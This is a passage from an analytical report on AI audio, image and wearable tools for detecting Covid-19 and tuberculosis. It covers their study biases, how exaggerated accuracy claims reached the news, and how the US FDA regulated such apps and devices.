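The team repeated the comparison on data from a University of Cambridge project, which had collected recordings of breathing, coughs and speech through an app since April 2020. Han, Xia and colleagues (2021), in *Sounds of COVID-19*, had used these data to test how much a study's design affects its results. They selected 2,478 English speakers who had reported a test result, 514 of them positive. With ages and genders balanced and different people in the training and test sets, their model had an AUC of 0.71 (0.65 to 0.77), a sensitivity of 65% and a specificity of 69%.

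They then introduced common flaws on purpose. In one experiment they divided the data by recording instead of by person, so some people had recordings in both the training and test sets. For those people, sensitivity rose to 84% and specificity to 78%, because the network could recognize their voices.

In another experiment, women made up 85% of the uninfected group but only 44% of the infected group. The model then tended to classify women as healthy. It correctly classified 93% of uninfected women but detected only 23% of infected women. When most of the infected speakers were Italian, the model classified nearly every uninfected Italian speaker as infected and missed three quarters of the infected English speakers. Language affected the results for speech recordings most and those for coughs only slightly. Han and colleagues found these errors by calculating the results for each group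 separately, because a single overall score can hide them.

They did not balance symptoms, which 84% of the infected participants had, compared with 49% of the uninfected. This seems to have affected the results, since specificity was 85% for uninfected people without symptoms but only 56% for those with symptoms, as one would expect if the model often mistook other illnesses for Covid-19. The model probably did not rely on symptoms alone, however, because its AUC was 0.66 among recordings from people with symptoms and 0.75 among those from people without. The group without symptoms included only 18 recordings from infected people.

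The Cambridge team also considered it promising that the AUC stayed at 0.71 when only 5% of the people tested were infected. But the AUC does not depend on prevalence. Sensitivity and specificity were both 65% in that test, so only about 9% of the positive results were correct.

Coppock and colleagues trained their own transformer on the Cambridge recordings and compared it with a symptom model, which this time included fever and loss of smell or taste. On coughs, the transformer's AUC was 0.68 (0.62 to 0.74) and the Cambridge network's was 0.66, while the symptom model reached 0.81 (0.76 to 0.86). In a simulated general population, symptoms again did better than audio (0.79 against 0.68), but the confidence intervals overlapped. These results show that the British finding was not peculiar to one set of recordings. Because the researchers trained a new model, it remains unclear how well one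 trained on the British recordings would work elsewhere.

### What the remaining accuracy might be

After matching, the audio model still did better than guessing. Covid-19 may have a faint effect on the voice that people cannot notice in themselves. The groups may also have differed in ways the team had not measured, such as unreported symptoms or the sound of the room. Some participants could also have known whether they were infected, because the rules allowed recordings made several days after a test result.

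Coppock and colleagues tried two ways of separating these explanations. In the first, they reduced each recording to 14 numbers that captured the main differences among uninfected people, and trained a simple model on them. They assumed that a model this crude could only be right because of confounding, so they removed the people it classified correctly from the test. For the remaining people, the average of the transformer's sensitivity and specificity was 51%, compared with 59% before the removal. However, removing the easiest cases would lower almost any model's score.

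In the second method, the researchers replaced each infected person's recording with the most similar one from an uninfected person, so every recording in the test came from someone without the virus. The support vector machine's AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.55. Since it did not fall to 0.50, they inferred that unmeasured confounders explained part of the original score. This is some evidence of confounding, but a hoarse infected person's closest match is probably hoarse too, so the replacement recordings may preserve some effects of the disease. The researchers call the results of both methods inconclusive.

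### Calculating whether a test is worth using

A higher AUC does not guarantee that a test does more good, because missed infections and false positives have different costs. Coppock and colleagues therefore calculated expected utility (EU), the average benefit per person tested:

EU = π × [(u₁₁ − u₀₁) × sensitivity + u₀₁] + (1 − π) × [(u₀₀ − u₁₀) × specificity + u₁₀]

Here π is the prevalence, and each u is the value of one possible outcome. The first digit of each subscript is the test result and the second is the person's true status, with 1 for infected and 0 for uninfected, so u₁₀ is the value of a false positive. The first half of the formula covers infected people and the second half uninfected people.

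The researchers measured all four values in infections prevented:

| Outcome | Value |
|---|---|
| True positive (u₁₁) | R − ε |
| False positive (u₁₀) | −ε |
| True negative (u₀₀) | 0 |
| False negative (u₀₁) | −δ |

R is the average number of people an infected person would infect without isolating. ε is the harm that isolation does to a person's health or education. If ε is 0.2, isolating five people does as much harm as one infection. δ is the number of extra infections that a false negative causes by making someone less careful. The values are based on the assumption that everyone with a positive result isolates and infects nobody.

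As an example, take the "any symptom" rule in the illustrative general population, with a sensitivity of 65%, a specificity of 80% and a prevalence of 2%. Let R be 1.5, ε be 0.02 and δ be 0. Then

EU = 0.02 × 1.48 × 0.65 − 0.98 × 0.02 × 0.20 = 0.015.

For every 1,000 people, the rule would detect 13 of the 20 infected and send 196 healthy people into isolation, with a net benefit equal to preventing about 15 infections. If the burden of isolating each person were ten times as great (ε = 0.2), the 13 true positives would be worth 16.9 prevented infections, but the burden of the false positives would equal 39.2 infections. The net loss of about 22 would make it better not to use the rule. With that burden, the rule would be worthwhile only above a prevalence of about 4.5%.

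The team calculated the highest EU that each model could reach with the best choice of cut-off, for several values of R, ε and the prevalence. The model with symptoms alone did best in some cases and the one with symptoms and audio in others, even though the combined model had the higher AUC. This supports the paper's title better than the AUCs do, but it also means that adding audio would help in some circumstances.

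### Uses that a questionnaire cannot cover

The published version of the paper names two exceptions to the argument that an app should simply ask about symptoms. One is passive monitoring, in which a device records sounds without anyone answering questions. The other is when people have a reason to give false answers. A traveller who wants to board a flight could deny having a cough but might find it harder to disguise a hoarse voice, so a model that only detects symptoms could still be useful. The British study provides little direct evidence on either use, because its participants volunteered and coughed on request.

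Researchers have begun to test passive monitoring for tuberculosis, a bacterial disease that usually affects the lungs. In *Evaluating smartphone-based cough frequency monitoring for tuberculosis screening and triage in Uganda*, Biché, Kayondo and colleagues (2026) used a phone app to record how often people coughed over 48 hours. They describe this as more objective than asking people about their cough. Counting coughs is easier than diagnosing a disease from them, because the app needs to recognize a cough but not its cause.

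There appears to be no published rebuttal of the British study. An earlier exchange, *Bias and privacy in AI's cough-based COVID-19 recognition* (2021), concerned the commentary in *The Lancet Digital Health* that had criticized the data behind many audio models. Humberto Perez-Espinosa and colleagues, who had built a cough model from clinically validated samples, wrote to the journal, and the commentators replied that their dataset was one of the better ones. But better labels do not remove recruitment bias, since the British team had a PCR result for every participant and its unmatched AUC was still far too high.

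### Newer studies of Covid-19 and tuberculosis

Some later Covid-19 studies balance age and gender but not symptoms. In one, *Fine-tuning Pre-trained Audio Models for COVID-19 Detection*, the models did poorly when the training and test recordings came from different public collections, with AUCs between 0.43 and 0.68. They did poorly even though the study compared infected people only with healthy ones, which should have made the task easier.

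Research on tuberculosis has gone further in controlling for symptoms, although most of the older studies did not control for them. Sahoo, Sahoo and colleagues pooled seven studies in *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence for tuberculosis detection from cough sounds* (2026) and found a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 89%. Those figures would meet WHO's targets of 90% and 70% for a tuberculosis triage test. But ten of the 14 studies in the full review had a high risk of bias from the choice of patients, and only one had tested its model in clinical practice. Several compared patients with healthy people, as many Covid-19 studies had done.

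The organizers of the CODA TB DREAM Challenge, a research competition, avoided this problem through recruitment. *Accelerating Cough-Based Algorithms for Pulmonary Tuberculosis Screening* (2025) describes the 2,143 people recruited as adults at outpatient clinics in seven countries who had all been coughing for at least two weeks, so the presence of a cough could not reveal who had tuberculosis. Unlike matching people afterwards, this approach does not require researchers to discard participants.

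The competition's models had AUCs between 0.689 and 0.743, much lower than the scores in the pooled studies. *External validation of cough-based algorithms for pulmonary tuberculosis screening* (2026) then tested them on 303 coughing adults in Lima, Peru, and the AUCs fell to between 0.480 and 0.615, even though the Peruvian team had collected the coughs in nearly the same way. ResApp's software had also done worse on new people, but this drop left some models no better than guessing.

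Part of the competition's data is now public, and Kafentzis and Selisios (2026) analyzed it in *Tuberculosis Screening from Cough Audio*. They kept all of a person's coughs in either the training or the test data. Using audio alone, their better model had an AUC of 0.70, a sensitivity of 69% and a specificity of 58%. They list an earlier study of the same 9,772 coughs that reported a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 96% after a single division into training and test data. If that division put coughs from the same person in both sets, the model could have recognized people, as in the Cambridge experiment.

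Adding clinical information to the cough data raised the AUC to 0.81. To find out how much the coughs add, one would need to compare this with the AUC for clinical information alone, as the British team did for Covid-19.

In *Why ML-based cough models do not generalize*, Zhang, Teijeiro and colleagues (2026) did test clinical information by itself. In data from Zambia, a simple formula using nine facts about each patient, such as age, weight loss and HIV status, had an AUC of 0.75, and the best audio model had 0.76. On the competition's data, which neither was trained on, the formula scored 0.66 and the audio model 0.58. The audio model scored higher, 0.74, on deliberate coughs from Kenya, so the researchers think coughs probably contain some information about tuberculosis.

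They also found out why audio models often fail in new places. One model, built to resemble the competition's best entry, gave higher scores to people from countries with more tuberculosis, even if they did not have the disease. Different countries had used different phones, so the model could have identified the country from the sound of the recording. Staff in Zambia had recorded many coughs on several devices at once. A model trained on one device generally did worse on another, even with the same patients. Training on three phones together gave an AUC of 0.732 on a separate audio recorder, compared with 0.655 to 0.725 for training on each phone alone.

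## Why claims were accepted before independent tests

Research papers gave weak evidence for accuracy figures as often as company announcements did. *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19* (2020) is a living review, updated as new studies appeared. In it, Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues rated diagnostic models, which estimate whether a person has Covid-19, and prognostic models, which mostly estimate how ill a patient will become.

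### Hundreds of models, few with a low risk of bias

The January 2021 version was the last to rate diagnostic models.

| | January 2021 version | Final version, July 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Models rated | 232, including 118 diagnostic | 606, all prognostic |
| High risk of bias | 226 (97%) | 545 (90%) |
| Unclear risk | 6 (3%) | 32 (5%) |
| Low risk | 0 | 29 (5%) |

In the first of these versions, Wynants and colleagues found that 55 of the 75 image-based models had an inappropriate or unclear study design. They considered only one diagnostic model promising, the Jehi model, which had an AUC of 0.84 among 2,295 people at new centres, 290 of them infected. Even so, they advised against using its online calculator without further validation, because the calculator did not match the published formula.

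The final version covers papers up to February 2021. In it, Wynants and colleagues single out eight prognostic models and recommend more validation for all of them. The four QCovid models predict hospital admission and death in the general population, while the PRIEST, ISARIC4C Deterioration, Carr and Xie models predict how patients will fare. None of the eight can be used to diagnose Covid-19 in a person with a cough.

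A high risk of bias is a reason to expect worse results on new patients. In *Disease progression of 213 patients hospitalized with Covid-19 in the Czech Republic*, a Czech team tested this on five previously published prognostic models. All five did worse than first reported, and none clearly beat a prediction from the patient's age alone.

### What medical apps promise in the store

Samuel, Neamtiu and Rahaman of the New Jersey Institute of Technology studied the claims of medical apps in general in *Could Medical Apps Keep Their Promises?* They collected the Google Play descriptions of 2,339 English-language health apps with more than 1,000 installations each. They picked out 33 descriptions they considered potentially misleading, then searched the rest for terms such as "diagnosis", "instant", "camera" and "entertainment purposes". They sorted the resulting 1,250 apps by what the apps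 claimed to do.

| Claimed function | Apps | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Measure something about the body | 430 | Heart rate, blood sugar, skin cancer |
| Treat a condition | 320 | Home remedies, hypnotherapy, pain relief |
| Help users assess themselves | 500 | Mental health, symptoms, pregnancy |

Some apps could not do what their developers promised. The group included 31 apps for measuring body temperature, but the researchers note that phones have no sensor for this, so the apps only stored numbers that users typed in. An app called Cardiac diagnosis (arrhythmia) had over a million installations but did not advise users to see a doctor. Another developer promised to "heal your DNA" but added that the app was for entertainment only.

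The study provides good evidence of what developers promised but little of how well their apps worked, because the team did not test them. The figure of 1,250 is not a count of false claims, since an honest description can also contain the word "camera". Some of the team's judgements are also doubtful. The team called skin cancer apps deceptive partly because they work without a blood test, but doctors confirm skin cancer with a biopsy. Samuel and colleagues cite an earlier review of 120 top-rated health apps, which found that most had no scientific support.

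### From a conference talk to a headline

In September 2022, Wafaa Aljbawi of Maastricht University presented a voice model at the European Respiratory Society's congress in Barcelona. The congress's press release, headed "Mobile phone app accurately detects COVID-19 infection in people's voices", reported 89% accuracy and called the model more accurate than rapid antigen tests. Scimex's *Hey Siri* passed the release on to journalists. A day after the talk, Business Report's *A new smartphone app can detect Covid-19 in voices* (2022) reported that the app would give a result in under a minute and might control entry to large gatherings. HealthDay's *AI Model May Detect COVID-19 Cases Using Voice Changes* (2022) was more careful, noting that the study was a preprint, a paper posted online before peer review.

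The preprint made more cautious claims than the press release. In *Developing a Multi-variate Prediction Model For The Detection of COVID-19*, Aljbawi, Simons and Urovi (2022) called their work exploratory. They had not yet tested the model on outside data and did not know whether it could distinguish Covid-19 from other respiratory illnesses. The only app they described was the one the University of Cambridge used to collect the recordings.

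The 89% came from 138 recordings. The model, an LSTM (a type of neural network for processing sequences), detected 56 of 63 positive recordings and correctly classified 67 of 75 negative ones, so sensitivity and specificity were both 89%. One table in the preprint gives a specificity of 83%, which does not fit these counts. Because there were so few positive recordings, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity is wide, from 79% to 95% by Wilson's method.

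The data have a more serious problem. The 4,352 participants mentioned in the abstract are the people who had used the Cambridge app, but the 893 recordings in the dataset came from 366 people, according to the preprint's background section. The researchers divided the data at random and mention no step to keep each person's recordings together. The model may therefore have recognized people's voices, as a network did when Han's team made this error on purpose.

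The comparison with antigen tests was also misleading. The researchers later cited a sensitivity of 65% and a specificity of 99% for these tests. If a share π of the people tested is infected, the antigen test gives the right result for 0.65π + 0.99(1 − π) of them, while the voice model does so for 0.89 whatever π is. The antigen test is more accurate unless more than 29% of the people tested are infected. At the entrance to a concert, where perhaps 1% of people are infected, the antigen test would be right 98.7% of the time.

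### The paper that followed

A full paper, *Developing a multi-variate prediction model for COVID-19*, by Yan, Aljbawi and colleagues, came out in August 2024, almost two years after the talk. They again used the 893 Cambridge recordings, but averaged the results of ten rounds of testing. They also tried HuBERT, a larger network that had already learned general features of speech from 960 hours of recordings, and repeated the work with Coswara, the public collection of volunteers' recordings.

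| Model | Recordings | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, 2022 preprint | Cambridge | 89% | 89% | No figure |
| LSTM, 2024 paper | Cambridge | 63% | 90% | 0.80 |
| LSTM, 2024 paper | Coswara | 29% | 93% | 0.66 |
| HuBERT, 2024 paper | Cambridge | 80% | 89% | 0.93 |
| HuBERT, 2024 paper | Coswara | 50% | 93% | 0.83 |

The type of model that made headlines now missed more than a third of the positive recordings from the same collection. On Coswara it missed 71%, even after the team had retrained it on Coswara recordings. Because of that retraining, the Coswara results show only how well the method works on a second collection and can't tell us how a finished app would perform on new users.

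HuBERT did better, and its AUC was still 0.90 when the uninfected group included only people with cold symptoms, which addresses the question the preprint had left open. But the team's method of dividing the data equalizes the share of positive recordings in each round and doesn't keep each person's recordings together, so the network could still have recognized people. Han's team did keep each person's recordings together and reached an AUC of only 0.71 on data from the same project.

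The labels are doubtful too. All the test results were self-reported, and 167 of the 308 positive recordings were made more than two weeks after the test, when many of the speakers had probably recovered. In the Coswara data, by contrast, Yan and colleagues labelled fully recovered people as negative. They also labelled people with an unidentified respiratory illness as positive.

### How much preprints were to blame

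Journalists had traditionally avoided medical preprints, but according to *Science in motion*, a study of how journalists use preprints, the urgency of the pandemic seems to have outweighed the risk for many. In *Reporting preprints in the media during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Van Schalkwyk and Dudek (2022) examined 80 articles from four South African news sites and concluded that preprints were still not used judiciously enough, despite published guidelines.

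Other evidence suggests that preprints were only a small part of the problem. *Making science public*, a review of journalists' use of research, cites a small study that found no significant difference in media coverage between preprints and peer-reviewed papers on Covid-19 treatments. It also cites a study that found the five Covid-19 papers with the most coverage had all passed peer review. News about peer-reviewed research can also mislead. *Changes in health communication in the age of COVID-19* cites estimates that between half and 90% of news coverage of research has problems, such as missing context or exaggerated conclusions. Reporters covering Semic RF's eye app had neither a preprint nor a peer-reviewed paper to check.

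### Urgency and poor data

Urgency, the most obvious explanation for the weak studies, explains only some of their errors. Wynants and colleagues accept that the earliest teams worked under severe time constraints. But in the final version of their review, 151 of the 606 models had a low risk of bias in everything except the statistical analysis. Those teams already had suitable patients and needed only a better analysis. Urgency also does not explain the voice model, which reached the news two years after tests had become widely available in many countries.

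There is better evidence that developers lacked good data. Wynants and colleagues found that several teams had used open datasets from the websites GitHub and Kaggle, often without giving the version or date, so nobody could tell how much their data overlapped. Clinical data were harder to get. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2020), a British research body, lists common problems including missing and poor-quality data, the need for data-sharing agreements and legal uncertainty. Yehudi, Hughes-Noehrer and colleagues, in *COVID-19*, interviewed fifteen data professionals around the world and concluded that many early efforts to share information were insufficient.

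Derek Driggs, one of the reviewers who found no X-ray or CT model ready for clinical use, said in MIT Technology Review's *Hundreds of AI tools have been built to catch covid* (2021) that researchers wanted to help quickly and that the only public collections had these flaws. According to the article, many AI researchers lacked the medical knowledge to notice the flaws, and many medical researchers lacked the mathematics to correct for them. This is plausible expert opinion, but nobody had measured it.

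Poor data explain why a model performed badly but not why its makers announced it with such confidence, since they could still have published a lower accuracy figure or a clear warning about the data.

### Rewards for new models and for money

Academic incentives may have led researchers to build new models rather than test existing ones. Bilal Mateen of the Wellcome Trust, a health research charity, told MIT Technology Review that researchers get no reward for the final steps between the laboratory and patient care. Laure Wynants said that doctors might have had something useful if teams had tested the available models instead of building similar ones.

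The counts in her review fit this explanation. The January 2021 version includes 208 new models and only 24 separate validations of existing ones. The final version includes 381 new models and 225 validations, so researchers did eventually do more of this work. Only 22 of the 225 validations had a low risk of bias, and all 22 came from a single study of 411 patients at one British centre. But the same pattern would appear if researchers had wanted to validate models but could not get the data or the models themselves. Of the 381 new prognostic models, 262 were presented without the underlying equation.

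The role of money is mostly conjecture. Pfizer changed the price it promised for ResApp because of a test result, so a good result could clearly be valuable. That does not show that any developer exaggerated to raise money, since a sincere but overconfident team might have made the same announcement.

### Disclaimers and unpublished results

A disclaimer lets a developer suggest a diagnosis without taking responsibility for one. Samuel and colleagues found many disclaimers at the end of long descriptions, where users may never see them. Zawati and Lang note in *Does an App a Day Keep the Doctor Away?* that many symptom checkers carry a warning that their output is not a diagnosis, and that it is unclear how users interpret the warning. A court might decide that linking a person's symptoms to a disease is a diagnosis despite the warning.

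The same companies could be much bolder in their marketing. Ada's website called it "the most accurate symptom assessment app". In one study that Zawati and Lang cite, Ada suggested the right condition just over 70% of the time, compared with about 32% for Babylon and 82% for general practitioners. There is good evidence that developers made large promises while including disclaimers, but none of these studies measured whether clearer warnings would have made users trust an app less.

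Developers also had no general duty to publish disappointing test results. Semic RF and the makers of XraySetu announced figures without releasing a study that others could check. Wynants and colleagues found models in clinical use that had no scientific publication, and online risk calculators whose makers would not share the unpublished paper. Laure Wynants told MIT Technology Review that some hospitals had signed non-disclosure agreements with AI suppliers, so doctors there could not name the software they used.

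If teams publish only their good results, chance alone can produce impressive figures. Suppose 100 teams each have an app with a true sensitivity of 70%, and each tests it on 40 infected people. On average, two or three teams will measure 85% or more by luck. If only those teams issue a press release, every app in the news will seem much better than it is, even though nobody has lied. We don't know how often this happened with Covid-19 apps, because unpublished results are hard to count. ResApp did announce its app's failure, but it was a listed company in the middle of a takeover.

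### When an untested tool was reasonable

Defenders of early tools can argue that an imperfect test was better than none while laboratory tests were scarce. Suppose a clinic has 1,000 patients, 100 of them infected, and only 100 PCR tests. Testing patients at random would find about 10 infections. If the clinic first screened everyone with a tool that had the LSTM's later figures of 63% sensitivity and 90% specificity, the tool would flag 63 infected and 90 uninfected patients. Using the 100 tests on those 153 patients would find about 41 infections, so even a mediocre tool could roughly quadruple the number found.

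This argument depends on the tool performing better than chance among those patients. A model that has learned only to recognize a scanner or a microphone would not, and the clinic would still find about 10. The tool also has to do better than the method staff would otherwise use, such as asking about fever and loss of smell. Somebody therefore has to test it first, at least on a small scale.

The defence also depends on what happens to people with a negative result. In this example the tool would miss 37 infected patients. They lose little if the clinic advises them to isolate like everyone else waiting for a test. But if it tells them they are healthy, they may infect others, and the tool may do more harm than good. The argument is therefore much stronger for using the tool to decide who gets a scarce test than for using it to let people into a concert or an office.

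Covid-19 tests stayed scarce for longer in some places than in others. Wynants and colleagues stopped rating diagnostic models because tests had become widely available after the summer of 2020, but some Indian cities still had testing waits of more than a week when XraySetu launched in May 2021. Given those waits, its makers could reasonably offer doctors a second opinion on an X-ray. The shortage did not justify announcing a sensitivity of 98.86% without a published study, because a doctor who has no other test has even more need to know how often this one is wrong.

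## How US regulators treated Covid-19 apps and AI screening devices

US rules for a Covid-19 app depended mainly on what its maker said it was for. The FDA left most symptom checkers alone, but a company needed the agency's permission to market an app that detected the infection.

### How intended use makes an app a medical device

Under US law, software can be a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The FDA's *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2022), a minor update of a 2019 version, gives the example of an app that switches on a light, which is not a medical device if people use it as an ordinary lamp but becomes one if the maker promotes it to doctors for examining patients. The FDA can infer the intended use from labels, advertisements and the maker's other statements, so a disclaimer alone does not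 determine whether an app is a medical device. For COVID AI, the free X-ray app, the FDA could have considered both the disclaimer and the promise of "more accurate diagnostics" on its App Store page.

The FDA counts software as a medical device if it turns a phone into an electronic stethoscope or analyzes a patient's data and gives that patient a diagnosis. A cough app that reports "Covid-19 likely" would therefore be a device, while an app that only records sound is not. The FDA does not enforce its rules against apps that help a patient send a doctor a picture of a wound, but this policy would not cover an app like EyeScan, which was supposed to interpret the picture itself.

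The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software for health professionals from FDA regulation, but only if the professional can check the basis for each recommendation without relying mainly on the software. The FDA still regulates software that detects disease in medical images, so describing an X-ray app as an aid for radiologists would not have exempted it. Developers who use an app only for research and do not distribute it commercially do not have to register it, although they may have to follow the rules for clinical investigations.

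### Which Covid-19 apps the FDA left alone

The FDA published a policy on Covid-19 software on 26 March 2020, according to the American Health Law Association's *Leveraging the FDA’s Digital Health Policies for COVID-19 Solutions*. MedTech Dive reported at the time that the agency did not consider most software for public health surveillance and communication to be medical devices, but described what the FDA did intend to regulate during the emergency as "murky".

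For other low-risk software, the FDA uses enforcement discretion, which means it does not intend to enforce the requirements for devices, even though the product may legally be one. Two of the examples on its website describe symptom checkers. One is software that uses a checklist of common symptoms to suggest possible conditions and advise on when to see a health professional. The other is a questionnaire that recommends the most suitable type of health care facility.

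| FDA's approach | Type of software | Covid-19 example |
|---|---|---|
| Not a device | Most public health surveillance and communication software | A health department's app for sending out local advice |
| Possibly a device, but no enforcement | Symptom checklists and questionnaires about where to seek care | A checker that tells users whether to stay at home or see a doctor |
| Regulated device | Software that gives a patient a diagnosis from their own data | An app that claims to detect infection from a cough |

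The examples in the last column illustrate how the policy applies and are not rulings on particular products. The distinction between the last two rows is small. A checker that lists Covid-19 among several possible causes of a fever fits the FDA's description of a checklist. If the same checker calculates an 80% chance that the user is infected, it comes much closer to a diagnosis, even if the questions and formula are identical.

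The FDA also temporarily relaxed some requirements. According to Morgan Lewis' *FDA Regulation of COVID-19 Apps, Digital Therapeutics, and Other Digital Health Technologies* (2020), companies could offer certain software for psychiatric disorders without the usual notification before marketing. Makers of FDA-cleared remote patient monitors could make limited changes without a new submission. These policies varied widely in scope and did not exempt Covid-19 software in general. *Advancing digital health* (2020), by FDA staff, explains how the temporary policies fitted into the agency's existing rules. The Federal Laboratory Consortium's *FDA scientists detail importance of digital health products in COVID-19 response* reports their defence that the flexibility covered only selected low-risk devices.

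### The legal test for emergency use authorization

A company with a regulated device could apply for an emergency use authorization instead of waiting for ordinary approval or clearance. The government first had to declare that the emergency justified such authorizations, which it did for medical devices on 24 March 2020. The FDA then had to conclude three things about each product:

- The disease can be serious or life-threatening.
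- It is reasonable to believe, from all the available scientific evidence, that the product may be effective and that its known and potential benefits outweigh its risks.
- There is no adequate, approved and available alternative.

The "may be effective" standard is deliberately low because proof can take longer than an emergency allows. The FDA's templates for swab and saliva tests set out the studies and minimum accuracy it recommended. Morgan Lewis notes that companies could gain immunity from most injury claims under a federal law, the PREP Act, but only if the FDA had authorized, cleared or approved their product for Covid-19.

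### The Tiger Tech armband

On 19 March 2021 the FDA authorized the Tiger Tech COVID Plus Monitor, an armband that uses machine learning to screen people without symptoms. The agency called it the first machine learning-based screening device of its kind for Covid-19 in its *Coronavirus (COVID-19) Update*.

The armband goes around the bare left arm above the elbow, where two light sensors measure the pulse for three to five minutes. A processor extracts features of the signal, such as the pulse rate. A trained model checks these for patterns linked to conditions such as hypercoagulation (blood clotting more easily than normal), which is common in Covid-19 patients. A red light means the model found such patterns, a green light means it did not, and a blue light means the result was inconclusive.

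Tiger Tech Solutions' armband does not detect the virus, and sepsis, cancer or a severe allergic reaction can also produce a red light. The armband's *Package Insert / Instructions for Use* therefore begins with a warning that it is "NOT a diagnostic device" and that nobody may use it to diagnose or rule out infection.

Two studies compared the armband's results with PCR in people without symptoms. The FDA reports the number of participants and the agreement with PCR, shown here as sensitivity and specificity. The 95% confidence intervals are calculated from those numbers with Wilson's method.

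| | Hospital study | School study |
|---|---|---|
| Infected participants | 69 | 7 |
| Uninfected participants | 398 | 412 |
| Sensitivity | 98.6% (92% to nearly 100%) | 100% (65% to 100%) |
| Specificity | 94.5% (92% to 96%) | 100% (99% to 100%) |

The armband missed one of the 69 infected people in the hospital study. The school study adds little evidence about sensitivity, because a device that detected only 65% of infections would still find all seven infected people in that study about 5% of the time.

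The FDA described the performance in the two studies as similar, but the specificities differ by more than chance can explain. At the hospital study's false-positive rate, about 23 of the 412 uninfected people at the school would have had a red light, but none did. One likely reason is that people in a hospital more often have other conditions that affect clotting or cause inflammation. If so, the armband might produce few false positives among healthy schoolchildren but more among older theatregoers. Neither the authorization letter nor the instructions describe the data Tiger Tech used to train the model, so it is hard to judge how well the results would apply to other groups.

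If staff screened 1,000 people without a fever, 1% of whom were infected, about 10 infected and 55 uninfected people would get a red light at the hospital study's rates, so only 15% of the red lights would be right. The armband's specificity is below the 98% that the FDA recommended for home antigen tests. The FDA's *Fact Sheet for Recipients* (2021) included the armband's rate of wrong red lights, about 6 in 100 uninfected people, but not the chance that a person with a red light was infected.

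### Limits on who could use the armband

The FDA authorized the armband only for trained staff to use on people over the age of five who had no symptoms and had just had a normal temperature reading. People could refuse the screening. Those with a red light were supposed to isolate or get a diagnostic test, while those with a green light still had to wear a mask and keep their distance. If the light was blue twice in a row, staff treated it as green. The FDA's public summaries do not report how many participants got a blue light, so it is unclear how many infected people could have passed through this way.

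The FDA suggested schools, workplaces, theme parks, stadiums and airports as possible settings for the armband. Screening takes three to five minutes per person, so ten armbands could screen at most 200 people an hour. That might be enough for a small school but not for a stadium.

After launch, the company also had to compare the armband with same-day PCR tests for 100 consecutive people with a red light and 1,000 with a green one, and finish within a year of starting distribution. This was a sensible design because it would measure how often each result was right in real use. At 1% prevalence, almost none of the 1,000 people with a green light would be infected if the armband was as sensitive as in the hospital study, but about five would be if it detected only half of infections.

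The company's advertising could not call the armband safe or effective for its authorized purpose, and had to state that the FDA had not cleared or approved it.

The armband met the requirement for "no adequate alternative" partly because the FDA defined its purpose narrowly. Rapid antigen tests already existed in March 2021, but they detected the virus itself rather than signs in the bloodstream, and those with only an emergency authorization did not count as approved products.

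### Cough, voice and photo apps

None of the cough and eye apps described in earlier sections is known to have received US authorization to detect Covid-19. Whether the FDA authorized a similar product from another company is less clear. When the agency authorized the armband, it called it the first "non-diagnostic" screening device of its type, which does not rule out a diagnostic app or one authorized later. Morgan Lewis reported in July 2020 that the FDA had authorized several software products for screening Covid-19 patients, but did not name them. Those products may have used fixed rules instead of machine learning, or been intended for hospitals instead of the public.

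### Warning letters

In 2021, the FDA sent a warning letter (*Anytime COVID Test LLC*) to a Florida company that sold an unauthorized device, a finger-prick antibody test for home use. The company's website promised results within 15 minutes and displayed a large FDA logo. The FDA gave the company 48 hours to describe how it was correcting the violations, and warned that it could seize the products or ask a court to stop the sales.

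Selling the test without permission was a violation and the logo was misleading, so the agency did not have to show that the test was inaccurate. The same rules would apply to an unauthorized app marketed for diagnosing Covid-19. But enforcement can be slow. The FDA first reviewed the company's websites on 9 October 2020, six months before it sent the letter.

In its warning letter *SeniorLife Technologies, Inc* (2025), dated 21 August, the FDA objected to an AI app for older people. The company had registered the app as equipment for measuring exercise, but its website offered a "quick pre-diagnosis" and a five-minute iPad test that followed the user's gaze to detect early signs of Alzheimer's disease. The FDA concluded that both were diagnostic uses, despite the term "pre-diagnosis", and that the company should have submitted the app for review before marketing it.

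The images in the Apple and Android stores included the FDA logo and the false label "FDA Approved". Inspectors also found that the company had no procedure for handling complaints, had never done a quality audit and had no written process for reporting injuries or malfunctions to the FDA. These failings matter because users' complaints are one of the few ways to discover an app's wrong results after launch.

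The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the law against deceptive advertising, can also challenge a false accuracy claim, whether or not the product is a medical device.

### The 2026 guidance on wellness products and decision support

On 6 January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on low-risk wellness products and on clinical decision support, which is software that helps health professionals make decisions. Martin Makary, then the commissioner, said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in AI. He also wanted clearer rules that would leave developers with less guesswork, according to Nixon Peabody's *For 2026 FDA signals shifts in digital health framework* (2026). Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that neither guidance document specifically mentions AI, and they considered it unusual that the FDA made changes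 of this size without first asking for public comment.

The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) replaced a 2019 version. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* summarizes how the policy applies to low-risk software. An app that encourages a healthy lifestyle and has no connection to disease is not a device. If an app links a healthy lifestyle to a lower risk of certain chronic diseases, the FDA uses enforcement discretion. An app that claims to detect Covid-19 fits neither category because its purpose is to identify an infection.

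Lawyers disagreed about how much had changed. Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) describes a "significant shift" that includes the FDA's withdrawal, one day later, of its guidance on the clinical evaluation of software. Boubker, in *Digital Health Policy*, also describes the new documents as relaxing the rules for wearable devices and AI tools. Honigman's *FDA’s Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies* accepts that companies have more flexibility in certain areas but argues that the documents are not wholesale revisions. AGG's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* emphasizes the added explanations and examples, which make it easier to predict how the FDA will classify a product.

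Honigman's reading seems more accurate for an app that diagnoses an infection, since guidance cannot change the legal definition of a device. The withdrawn document was not binding either, so its removal did not end any legal duty to provide evidence. But it clearly described good evidence for developers, and a small company without regulatory experience may miss having it.

### Health chatbots

Intended use is a poor guide to how the FDA should treat general chatbots. A company can promote a chatbot as an assistant for any task, without mentioning diagnosis, while many users ask it whether they have Covid-19.

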